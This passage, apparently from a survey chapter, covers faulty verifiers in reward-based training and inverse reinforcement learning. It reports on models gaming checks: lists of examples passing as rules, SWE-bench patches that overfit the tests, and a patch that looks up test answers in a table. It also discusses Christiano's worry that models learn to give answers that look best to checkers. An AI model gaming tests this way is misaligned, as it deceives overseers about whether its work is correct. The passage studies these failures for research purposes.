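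Helff and colleagues also claim more broadly, on weaker evidence, that the behaviour is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B both had such training, and neither produced a list in 1,000 puzzles. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained this way for longer, produced thirteen. So the training does not always lead to lists, and its length may matter. Alternatively, lists may appear only when the training tasks reward them, as the puzzles did in the controlled run.

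Helff and colleagues had to presume how the GPT models were trained, because OpenAI has not published the method. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the roughly 500 lists in the evaluation, so the pattern depends heavily on one of these models. The Ministral models, the comparison group that reasons at length but had no such training, produced no lists. But only 47% to 61% of their answers were valid in the logical notation, and an invalid answer cannot pass either check.

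All the results come from one family of puzzles. They show what a model does when the question calls for a rule but the verifier also accepts a list, but not how often ordinary users would get such a list.

### Which rules survive renaming

The renaming test exposes answers that depend on names, but not answers that depend on the wrong attributes. Suppose every red car in a puzzle happens to be short, and no westbound train has a short car. Then "A train goes east if it has a short car" is a proxy rule that passes both checks, because renaming doesn't change the cars' lengths.

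A model could even write a list that passes both checks. It could describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes and join the descriptions with "or". The list would pass if no westbound train matched any of the descriptions, but it would be useless for most new trains. A near-zero gap between the two rewards therefore shows that the model has stopped using names, but not that it has found the intended rule. Detecting the other failures requires held-out trains labelled by someone who knows the intended rule.

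### Code that passes the tests it can see

Programming has the same problem in a less obvious form. A software test runs a program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one, so a set of tests is a set of examples. A program can pass all of them and still give wrong results on other inputs.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured this on 449 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. An open bug report usually comes without a test, so many automatic repair systems have a language model write one. Ahmed and colleagues used one existing system to write a patch (a change to the code) and another to write a test, giving each the bug report and the old code. They then ran the project's own tests, which neither system had seen.

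Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, produced 229 patches that passed the generated tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed the real ones. For the older GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33%). Ahmed and colleagues then let the model revise its patch or its test when the two disagreed. Claude produced 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the real ones, raising its overall failure rate to 25.5%. Hiding the text of the generated test from the model did not help, and 13 of the 18 revised patches that passed it still failed the real tests. The study involved no training, so the rate rose just from revising patches and tests until they agreed.

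One example concerns Django, a framework for building websites. According to the bug report, stored data should appear as JSON, with double quotation marks. The generated test contained a single dictionary. The revised patch converted values to JSON and showed a blank placeholder whenever the conversion failed. It passed the generated test but failed the real tests, which included a value that JSON cannot represent. Django's developers wanted that value shown as ordinary Python text.

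This patch implements a general method rather than a lookup rule. The method works for most values but mishandles a case that the one visible example did not cover. Ahmed and colleagues say they did not try to separate failures caused by narrow code from those caused by weak tests, so the 50 failures should not count as 50 attempts to cheat.

### Weak tests without special cases

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied how weak tests affect a model during training. The tasks were short programming exercises from a collection called MBPP, which originally had about three tests per task. Another project had added about 105 more per task. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 tasks, using the original tests to set the reward in one set of runs and the added tests in another. Each set had five runs of 400 steps.

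The model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other model but scored 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks. Zhang found with 95% confidence that the held-out gap was below 0.75 points. The weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but did little measurable harm to the model.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the added tests. About 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty added tests, inputs the task did not allow or time limits. Zhang also searched for programs tailored to the tests and found no signs of them. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, whereas a learned trick would probably have recurred. Untrained copies of the model already made the same kinds of mistake, and the share of rewarded errors didn't grow during training. Zhang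 interprets this to mean that training with the weak tests left existing mistakes uncorrected but did not teach the model new ones. Two other small models gave similar results, but larger models or longer training might not.

A weak check taught Helff and colleagues' model to list the examples but left Zhang's models almost unchanged. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests that the difference depends on how many questions share the same accepted mistake. Li, Pandey and Chen trained a tiny network to multiply single digits on 64 questions, with a verifier that also accepted one chosen wrong answer per question. In some runs the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each question, and in others it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64.

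Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted each mistake on only one question, the figure fell to 2.5%. When it accepted one mistake on every question, the figure ended at 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs. With a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. Because the network uses shared weights, each rejection of an answer on one question makes that answer less probable on the others too. A mistake that the verifier accepts on only one question therefore becomes less probable because of the rejections on all the others.

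Listing the trains works on every puzzle, whereas a faulty MBPP program passes the tests for only one exercise. This difference fits the account, but Li and colleagues offer that account only as a hypothesis about language models. Shared mistakes in their experiment involved the same two digits, while two lists of trains have only their method in common.

### Special cases written for the tests

Larger coding systems sometimes produce code that makes sense only as a response to a test. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked a public set of 5,016 worked solutions that developers had used to train a coding model. The developers had kept each solution because its patch passed the task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches beside the reference solution and found that 169 gave a different result on a case that the bug report described. A language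 model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. After a different model reviewed them too, both models had judged 6.4% of the 873 wrong, and at least one had judged 10.5% wrong. No person labelled any of the cases.

One of the wrong patches skipped the path that the test examined. Another recognised the random numbers that the test would generate and looked up the answers in a table. The code doesn't show whether the model "meant" to cheat, but the table is purely a lookup rule, with no use outside that test. Other wrong patches were of a different kind. One, for example, loaded only 400 of 589 components. In a newer training set, Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan found nine wrong patches among 384. Seven were incomplete fixes or broke something else, and two belonged to tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes. None of the nine needed a special case to pass.

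It also matters whether anyone has asked the model to look for a loophole. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repair of a coding benchmark in which the maintainers fixed or removed 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 search 100 of the remaining tasks for wrong patches that would pass the tests, and it found them for 23 tasks. One such patch was a table with sixteen entries, one for each query in the tests. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, the same kind of attack succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Yet when Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the benchmark's public leaderboard, the reviews confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. All these counts are minimums, since the checks can miss errors. Tests therefore seem to permit far more lookup rules than models submit unprompted, although training that rewards such answers could narrow the difference.

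### Stricter tests can reject the intended rule

Adding tests catches a program that only lists the examples, because a table of sixteen answers fails on the seventeenth query. But an added test can also reject correct programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how a project called SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 500 SWE-bench tasks. Its developers first found 53 tasks in which the new tests required some detail of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests. The strengthened tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

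Tests that are too strict are also common in training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding models. Where a test looked too narrow, a coding agent wrote another patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference in the suspect detail. In 1,091 tasks, the auditors concluded that the tests rejected a correct patch, though only one of the two model families involved upheld that conclusion in 128 of these.

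Such tests reward a model for guessing details that the task never stated. They may favour a narrower rule than the user intended, so adding tests does not always bring the reward closer to the intended rule. Tests written by language models need particular care. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, the reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result.

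### What an audit adds

In September 2026, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed what happens when training continues against a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. They assume for simplicity that it accepts every correct one. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then

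C = p(1 − q)

The reward depends only on *p*, so training pushes *p* up regardless of *q*. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the average reward rises by more than half, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.40 to 0.32. In general, this share falls whenever *p* times the rate at which *q* rises exceeds (1 − *q*) times the rate at which *p* rises.

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on *q*. Accepted errors contribute to each weight update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a larger share tends to grow faster. A change that makes correct answers more probable than rejected ones may also make accepted errors more probable still, though this second effect can instead reduce *q*. In a simple simulation, correctness rose when *q* started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5.

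Their central result is that no monitoring program can tell from the training record alone whether some of the answers the verifier accepted are wrong. The record consists of the questions, the answers, the verifier's verdicts and everything computed from them. Because training uses only the verdicts, the same verifier produces the same record whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Nor can a program that uses only the record guarantee to reduce the errors without also reducing correct answers.

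The argument has the same form as the count of email rules, in which the labels gave no basis for choosing between the rules that fit. It does not rule out monitors that use outside knowledge. The renaming test is one such monitor, because it relies on the knowledge that a train's name should not affect its direction. Human demonstrations might also supply outside knowledge.

Moya and colleagues use audits to check whether accepted answers are really correct. Their correction makes the audited errors less probable, but removes the part of that change that would alter how fast the acceptance rate grows. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, correct answers then increase by as much as errors decrease.

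Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with half a billion weights. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer during training and applied the correction, 97.2% of the test answers were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were.

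The experiment made the error unusually easy to learn, because the questions contained it and the model had already practised it in an earlier stage of training. Auditing a quarter of all accepted answers would also be a lot of work for people in a large training run. Gupta and Joshi describe a related remedy, in which training switched to a fully reliable verifier at regular intervals. Switching every ten steps was enough to turn a lasting stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse in accuracy required switching every two steps.

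A developer with a limited budget therefore has to choose which errors to remove. In the multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the verifier. The first removed a mistake that worked on every question, and the second removed mistakes that each worked on only one. Both eliminated the same number of accepted wrong answers, but the first left the network 8 percentage points more accurate than the second at the learning rate they selected, and 38 points more accurate at a higher one.

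The audits must also be accurate. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate labels can weaken their correction, and developers who cannot afford human auditors will be tempted to use language models. In Rajan's repair experiment, a language model judged whether each new test would block a known wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of the model's "yes" judgements by running the code, and 31 were correct.

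## Rewards inferred from few demonstrations

A person who demonstrates a task supplies knowledge that a faulty verifier lacks, but her demonstration does not include a score or specify her goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from her behaviour a reward function that would explain it. A reinforcement-learning program can then maximise that reward in situations she never demonstrated.

The method appeals to designers because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that even inserting a peg using only camera images requires a non-trivial reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which researchers inferred how an expert pilot weighed 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the inferred reward to train a helicopter to fly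 advanced manoeuvres.

### Five rewards for one walk

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock in cell 5. A robot can only move left or right, and it stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. A person steers it from cell 2 to cell 5 and keeps pressing right after it arrives. Assume the learner also knows that she would press right in cell 1.

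Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given behaviour optimal, meaning that no other behaviour earns more in the long run. Let R list the reward for being in each cell, and let γ be the discount, the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Let P<sub>1</sub> be the table of where the demonstrated action leads from each cell, and P<sub>a</sub> the same table for another action. Let V list the value of each cell, which is its reward plus the discounted value of the next cell. Then V = R + γP<sub>1</sub>V, which gives V = (I − γP<sub>1</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R, where I is the identity matrix.

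Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition in a few lines. The reward for the current cell is the same whatever she presses, so only the value of the next cell matters. The demonstrated action is optimal exactly when it leads to cells worth at least as much as those the other actions lead to:

(P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>1</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R ≥ 0 for every other action a

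In the corridor this means V(2) ≥ V(1), V(3) ≥ V(1), V(4) ≥ V(2), V(5) ≥ V(3) and V(5) ≥ V(4). If every reward is zero, every value is zero and all five inequalities hold. The reverse inequalities, which would apply if she had pressed left, hold too. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that all behaviour is optimal under the zero reward, so the zero reward is always a possible solution.

The table lists the zero reward and four others that make her behaviour optimal. The last column shows what a robot starting in cell 2 would do if someone moved the dock to cell 1. (The reward for moving right depends on the action, so the comparison for that row also has to include the reward for the press itself.)

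| Reward | Written out | Best behaviour, dock in cell 5 | Best behaviour, dock in cell 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 everywhere | Anything | Anything |
| Visited cells | 1 in cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Anything that avoids cell 1 | Anything that avoids cell 1, and so the dock |
| Moving right | 1 for each press of right | Go right | Go right, away from the dock |
| Cell 5 | 1 in cell 5 | Go right | Go right, away from the dock |
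| Dock | 1 wherever the dock is | Go right | Go left to the dock |

If she wanted the robot to charge, only the dock reward is right. The reward for visited cells is close to a lookup rule, and the rewards for moving right and for cell 5 are proxies. The zero reward is degenerate. It fits any demonstration because it gives every behaviour the same score.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell's own correction was to prefer rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next-best one by a wide margin. They maximise

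Σ<sub>s</sub> min<sub>a</sub> [(P<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>a</sub>)(I − γP<sub>1</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>R](s) − λ Σ<sub>s</sub> |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and a limit on the size of each reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the reason for the limit, which is that the rewards would otherwise be unbounded. The λ term, called an L1 penalty, is a simplicity score for rewards that leaves most cells with none.

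With a discount of 0.9, the margins in the corridor add up to 0 for the zero reward, 2 for a reward on the visited cells and about 6.9 for a reward on cell 5. If rewards can range from −1 to 1 and there is no penalty, the winning reward function assigns 1 to cell 5 and −1 to every other cell. For any λ between 2 and 6.9, only cell 5 has a nonzero reward. Above 6.9, the penalty outweighs the margin and the zero reward wins.

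Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a probabilistic approach in 2008. The learner counts features along the demonstrated path, such as the number of presses of right. It then looks for a probability distribution over paths that has the same average counts and is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has the form

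P(path) ∝ exp(w · f(path))

where f lists the feature counts and w their weights, which together make up the reward. Three presses starting from cell 2 can produce eight paths. Under the zero reward, all eight are equally likely, so the demonstrated one has a probability of 1/8. A reward for visited cells can raise this only to 1/3, however large its weight, because two other paths also stay within cells 2 to 5. A reward for pressing right or for ending in cell 5 can bring it as close to 1 as one likes. A single perfect demonstration therefore drives the weights up without limit unless a penalty or a prior holds them down.

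Bayesian methods keep a weight for every candidate reward instead of choosing one, and update the weights after each demonstration. In the version by Ramachandran and Amir, which Arora and Doshi summarise, the probability of an action *a* in situation *s* is proportional to

exp(Q(s, a) / β)

where Q(s, a) is the long-run reward from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. A larger β means a more erratic demonstrator. With β = 1, her three presses have a probability of 0.56 under the cell 5 reward and also under the dock reward, 0.39 under moving right, 0.18 under visited cells and 0.125 under zero. If all five start with equal weight, cell 5 and the dock end up with 31% each. After ten identical demonstrations they have 49% each, and the other three have almost nothing.

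The victory over moving right is less solid than it looks. It depends on both rewards having size 1. If each press of right earned 2 instead, the presses would have a probability of 0.68, and moving right would lead. Since nobody observes the size of a reward, the prior has to say which sizes are plausible. (The L1 penalty corresponds to a prior that falls off exponentially with size.)

Another way to exclude the zero reward is to contrast the demonstrator with someone who does badly. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, maximise

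r · (d<sub>e</sub> − d<sub>sub</sub>)

over the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal or nearly so. Here *d*<sub>e</sub> gives the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends on each pairing of situation and action, and *d*<sub>sub</sub> gives the same for a poor policy, such as choosing actions at random. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) In the corridor, the demonstrator spends 73% of her discounted time in cell 5, and random presses would spend 12% there. She spends less time than random presses would in each of the other four cells. If the reward may depend only on the cell, the contrast therefore assigns 1 to cell 5 and −1 everywhere else.

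Kim and colleagues tested their methods on small random problems with ten situations and two actions, repeating each setting 200 times. Their methods generally learned rewards that led to behaviour closer to the true optimum than a standard likelihood method did. Adding human comparisons between pairs of recordings improved the results further.

In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, proposed a penalty on actions that nobody demonstrated but that look optimal under the candidate reward. For every pairing of situation and action that no demonstrator used, the reward must satisfy

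v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] − r(s, a) ≥ δ

Here *v* is an upper estimate of the best long-run reward from each situation, and *s′* is the situation that follows. The left side measures how far the action falls short of that estimate, and the penalty requires a shortfall of at least δ. Under their theorem, a policy that spends a share *m* of its discounted time on unobserved pairings earns at least δm − ε less than the best policy, where ε is the user's declared limit on how far the best demonstrator falls short of optimal.

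In the corridor, the penalty eliminates the zero reward and the reward for visited cells, since both make pressing left in cell 3 as good as pressing right. It does not eliminate a lookup rule that gives a reward of 1 for each exact pairing of cell and press in the recording and 0 for everything else. The penalty can push a learner towards such a rule. If two equally short routes lead to a dock and the demonstrator happens to take one, the learner has to treat the other as worse.

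The main experiments in that paper used a contrast with a poor policy instead of the new penalty. One used a 20-by-20 grid with twenty portals, where each demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal. The score measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the optimum under the learned reward, so lower was better. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to twenty, the average score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of a maximum entropy method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum likelihood methods tend to give more reward to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is a mistake they all make.

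A second experiment used a small language model and arithmetic problems that called for five tools. Each demonstrator was competent in one tool. The learned scores ranked the optimal answer above a nearly optimal one in 70% of comparisons on average, against 32% for the maximum entropy method. Giving every answer the same score would have counted as 50%. These gains depend on the limits declared for each demonstrator's errors, and users may not know those limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

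None of these corrections distinguishes a reward for being in cell 5 from a reward for being at the dock. The dock was in cell 5 throughout, so both rewards give the same margins, path probabilities and shares of time. A learner that describes situations only by cell number cannot represent the dock reward. If a learner has both features, "in cell 5" and "at the dock", it can divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing how well the reward fits.

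### What unlimited data leave open

Even endless recordings from the same corridor would not break this tie. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) determined which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. They call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a group of candidates but not to a single one.

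Their results depend on the demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator shows which actions are best but not by how much, and her recordings provide little information about places she never goes. Suppose the true reward is 1 in cell 5 and she starts in cell 2. The reward in cell 1 could then be any number below 0.81, even minus a million, without changing her route. At 0.81, turning back and staying in cell 1 would be as good as walking to cell 5. A robot that later has to work in cell 1 could behave very differently depending on which of these rewards it inferred.

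A noisy demonstrator gives away more, because she chooses a slightly worse action more often than a much worse one. If her errors follow the exponential formula above exactly and the data are unlimited, two kinds of change to the reward remain invisible. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each situation and changes the reward for each step to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ rises from 0 in cell 1 to 4 in cell 5. A step from cell 2 to cell 3 then earns an extra 0.8, while the step back loses 1.1. These extra terms cancel along any path, leaving only −Φ for the starting cell, so the best behaviour is unchanged even though the new reward appears to favour moving right. This remains true if the dock moves. Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity is harmless when every candidate leads to the same outcome in the intended use.

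The other invisible change is more harmful. Imagine a floor where pressing right moves the robot 80% of the time and otherwise it slips and stays put. A reward of 1 for moving and 0 for slipping averages 0.8 per press. A reward of 8 for moving and −28 for slipping has the same average, so we cannot tell the two apart from any amount of behaviour on this floor. On a floor where the robot slips half the time, the same rewards average 0.5 and −10.

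Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for any target average reward. Wherever an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward function that fits the original data perfectly will produce that average. So the data can't guarantee that a reward learned in a simulator will suit a real robot. The proof requires rewards that depend on what happens after an action. If the reward depends only on the current situation and the action, the icy-floor ambiguity disappears, though the designer, rather than the data, supplies that restriction.

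Varied data help more than repeated data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, for demonstrators with this kind of randomness, watching the same person in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant. In the corridor example, we could vary the environment by moving the dock and recording one more walk.

Comparisons between fragments of behaviour also give information about the reward. In the theory, a person who compares every possible pair of fragments, and whose errors follow the exponential formula, reveals the reward for every step that can occur. A person who never errs reveals less, because her choices only rank the fragments, whereas the frequency of errors shows how large the differences are. Skalse and colleagues add that real demonstrators are rarely optimal and rarely err in exactly the way a formula assumes.

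### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that a system trying to learn both a person's preferences and her errors cannot separate them using only her behaviour and a preference for simplicity. They split a person into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, and the learner sees only the behaviour.

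Three explanations of the walk to the dock show the difficulty:

- She wants the robot at the dock and acts rationally.
- She steers the robot to the dock from habit, wherever the dock is, and wants nothing.
- She wants the robot kept away from the dock and always picks the worst available action.

All three predict every press, in this corridor and in any other. They disagree completely about how to help her.

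Scoring the explanations by simplicity does not settle which one is right. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest description of everything she would do. Any planner and reward that together reproduce her behaviour also describe it, so no such pair can be much shorter than K. The habit explanation comes close to that minimum, because its planner is the description of her behaviour and its reward is zero. A fully rational planner with a reward for "whatever she does" comes equally close, and so does the same pair with both planner and reward reversed. An accurate account of her preferences and mistakes may well be longer, because it must also specify which actions were mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't supply that information.

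Counting bits alone also does little to rule out the mirror image of the right answer. The two reversals might take four extra bits, which would give the mirror image a sixteenth of the right answer's weight. Later observations can't reduce that fraction, because both explanations always make the same predictions.

One reply is that the shortest description of a person's behaviour may itself contain her preferences. A program that stores her aims and works out actions from them could be far shorter than a list of everything she would do, so the intended explanation might be nearly as short as any other. This weakens the claim that the true explanation is probably more complicated. But length still doesn't single out the intended explanation, because the habit explanation can use the same short program as its planner and set the reward to zero. To prefer the intended explanation, a learner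 has to consider how the program is organised as well as how long it is, and it has to know which part to call a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the learner needs assumptions about which behaviour reflects what people want. One such assumption, that people usually do what serves their aims, rules out both the habit and the mirror image. Rohin Shah and colleagues explored the use of such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to stand in for the planner, and gave it either some tasks whose rewards were already known or a starting assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. A person's statements about her aims could also help, but the learner must then assume that she is mostly sincere and knows what she wants.

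The argument does not refute the methods for the corridor, because each of them fixes the planner in advance. The maximum margin method assumes an optimal demonstrator, and the Bayesian method assumes one whose errors follow a formula. The argument does show that their apparent success comes from these assumptions. If the assumed planner is wrong, the learner will explain the demonstrator's mistakes as things she wanted.

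### When the reward recognises the recording

In larger tasks, a neural network usually represents the reward. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, from 2016, trains two networks against each other. The first, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's recordings from the agent's attempts. The second controls the agent and receives a higher reward when the discriminator rates the agent's behaviour as more likely to be the expert's. As the agent improves, the discriminator must detect subtler differences.

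With few recordings, the discriminator can succeed without learning anything about the task. It may memorise the recordings, or rely on a difference in lighting on the day the expert worked. The agent then earns little reward even when it does the task well, because it cannot change the lighting. If the discriminator gives high scores to the expert recordings it trained on but scores held-out ones as low as the agent's attempts, it has memorised the training recordings. Held-out recordings from the same day would not reveal that a discriminator relies on the lighting.

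In 2018, Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues responded with the variational discriminator bottleneck, which limits how much information about each observation the discriminator can use. This makes memorising harder, but a simple cue such as brightness takes very little information to encode, so it can still get through.

Zolna, Reed and colleagues addressed such cues in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019). They trained simulated robot arms from camera images and human demonstrations, and found that the standard method failed when the discriminator could rely on details irrelevant to the task. Their version required the discriminator to do no better than chance on images that could not show skill, such as those from the start of an attempt, because any difference it found there had to be incidental. This constraint gave the agent a useful reward on tasks where the standard method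 had not. The remedy relies on outside knowledge, since a person has to say which images contain no evidence of skill.

Learning from preference comparisons avoids training two networks against each other, but it has the same underlying problem. A person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict the person's choices. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models that predicted held-out comparisons with very little error, yet agents that maximised the learned rewards performed poorly. Irrelevant features that varied with the true reward made the problem worse, as did mistaken choices and missing information about the situation.

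A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still fail when an agent is trained to maximise its reward. Suppose that in every comparison the better robot also moves its arm more. A model that rewards arm movement will predict nearly all the choices correctly. An agent trained on that model can move its arm far more than any robot in the comparisons did, to the point where more movement no longer goes with better performance. Tien and colleagues observed this pattern, with predicted rewards rising while true rewards stayed low. The theoretical result that comparisons can reveal the whole reward does not apply here, because it assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible kind.

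### Needing less from each user

A learner can make do with fewer examples from one user if it has learned from others which differences people care about. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train a network on the choices of many people to produce a set of shared features φ, such as might correspond to brevity or politeness in a language model's answers. Each user then has her own weights:

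r<sub>user</sub>(x) = w<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>k</sub>φ<sub>k</sub>(x)

For a new user, the features stay fixed and the learner estimates only the weights, which can greatly reduce the number of answers it needs. If there are six features and each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 729 possible rewards, and ten well-chosen comparisons could be enough to find the right one. Learning a separate value of −1, 0 or 1 for each of a thousand situations would take at least 1,585 yes/no answers.

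Shared features could also break the tie in the corridor. If the learner had found from other people's choices that docks matter and cell numbers don't, it could infer from the first walk alone that the goal was the dock. But a learner limited to those features would fail a user who wanted the robot parked in cell 5. The features could not express her reward, so the learner could not recover it from further comparisons.

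The alternative is to ask her about a case that separates the remaining candidates. Arora and Doshi describe learners that request further demonstrations in situations where the candidate rewards disagree most. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues went further in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), where the learner invents the behaviour it asks about. It uses a model of the environment to generate possible episodes, and the user labels them with rewards. Some of the episodes are ones about which the learner is most uncertain. Others are ones it expects to be very good or very bad, or that look unlike anything it has asked about before. (Systems that learn programs from examples put similar questions to their users.)

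Asking the user about episodes with very high predicted rewards directly tests for the arm-waving problem. If the learner has learned to reward movement instead of success, these episodes will show a robot flailing about, and the user can reject them before anyone trains an agent on that reward. The user can also teach the learner that crashes are bad without letting a real car leave the road. Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. The learned rewards carried over to new starting conditions better than those from earlier methods.

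In the corridor, one question would be enough to separate the two candidates. The learner shows the user an imagined dock in cell 1 and asks whether the robot should go there or to cell 5. Even if she answers such questions wrongly one time in ten, her reply changes the candidates' probabilities from 49% each to about 89% and 10%, which ten more identical walks could not have done. The learner can ask this only if its model of the environment can generate a corridor with the dock elsewhere. A model built only from recordings in which the dock never moved might not generate one.

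## Plausibility penalties: scoring rules by human judgement

A plausibility penalty adds a term to the learner's score that grows as people, or a model standing in for them, find a rule less credible. With this term, the learner can reject a rule that is short and fits every example but that nobody would believe. The penalty draws on users' knowledge of what a sensible rule looks like, which applies to every case, whereas a user's answer about an imagined dock covers only that case.

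### Networks and people have different priors

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued for this kind of correction in 2020. Depending on the details of training, a network may favour small weights, solutions that gradient descent finds most easily, or solutions that still work when training switches off random parts of the network. Christiano objected that none of these priors comes close to what a person would believe after studying the same data, so networks need more examples than they should and generalise in ways that people do not endorse.

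In *Better Priors as a Safety Problem*, Christiano explains why this could be dangerous. Suppose developers train a model on questions whose answers they can check. Both "give the most accurate answer" and "give the answer that will look best to the people checking" fit the training data. These rules differ only on questions that nobody can check, some of which may matter greatly. The second rule could well be simpler, since it involves only facts that people can verify. Christiano also worries about a network that has a simple aim of its own and predicts well only while doing so serves that aim. A person who could read the second rule or the network's aim would reject it, but the training score doesn't account for that judgement.

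Researchers can estimate a human prior over rules, at least for small problems. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a Bayesian learner whose candidate rules are sentences in ordinary language. With its prior fine-tuned to people's judgements, the learner predicted how people generalise on problems about numbers and sets, how unsure they were, and how their judgements changed as the number of examples grew from a few to a few dozen.

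### Pointing at a horse

In a 2018 post, *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*, Charlie Steiner examined a more ambitious lesson. His system has three parts. One learns to predict the world from unlabelled observations. Another learns from a few labelled examples of good behaviour to classify predicted futures as good or not. The third chooses actions that lead to futures the classifier rates as strongly good. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) quotes the core of the argument against this design. What people mean by "good" is a very small target, and many other concepts match the examples about as well. The learner lacks the skill of reference, which is the ability to work out what someone is pointing at.

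This suggested supplying the missing skill. In an unpublished draft, Steiner imagined training a system on a game in which it sees some objects and has to identify the category that a person would find obvious. He compared the task to teaching an ancient Roman. A little gesturing would get the Roman to pick out horses, even though a program that recognises horses might be very long. The Roman would need a long course of instruction to pick out potassium-40, even though it is physically much simpler. In the Roman's encoding, "horse" has a short code and "potassium-40" a long one. A learner with a similar encoding could learn "horse" from a few examples, because its simplicity penalty would also act as a plausibility penalty.

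Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a humanlike encoding helps. In 2024, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that agents whose representations of the world resembled people's could learn human values more quickly and more safely.

Steiner came to think that reference was not a separate skill that could be added to the original design. If people supply examples of strawberries, the rule that best predicts their choices is "things these people would give as examples", which includes a plastic strawberry good enough to fool them. One can tell the learner to look for what the people intended, but then it has to identify which part of the world "the people" are, which itself requires reference.

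He also doubted that there is always a definite intention to find. People have no exact definition of a heap, and what they call one varies with the context, as do their judgements of what is good. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the simpler assumption that a person's values assign a number to every outcome she cares about. Even then, the learner must predict the rest of her values from a limited sample, which the paper calls the value generalisation problem.

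### Searching for instructions instead of weights

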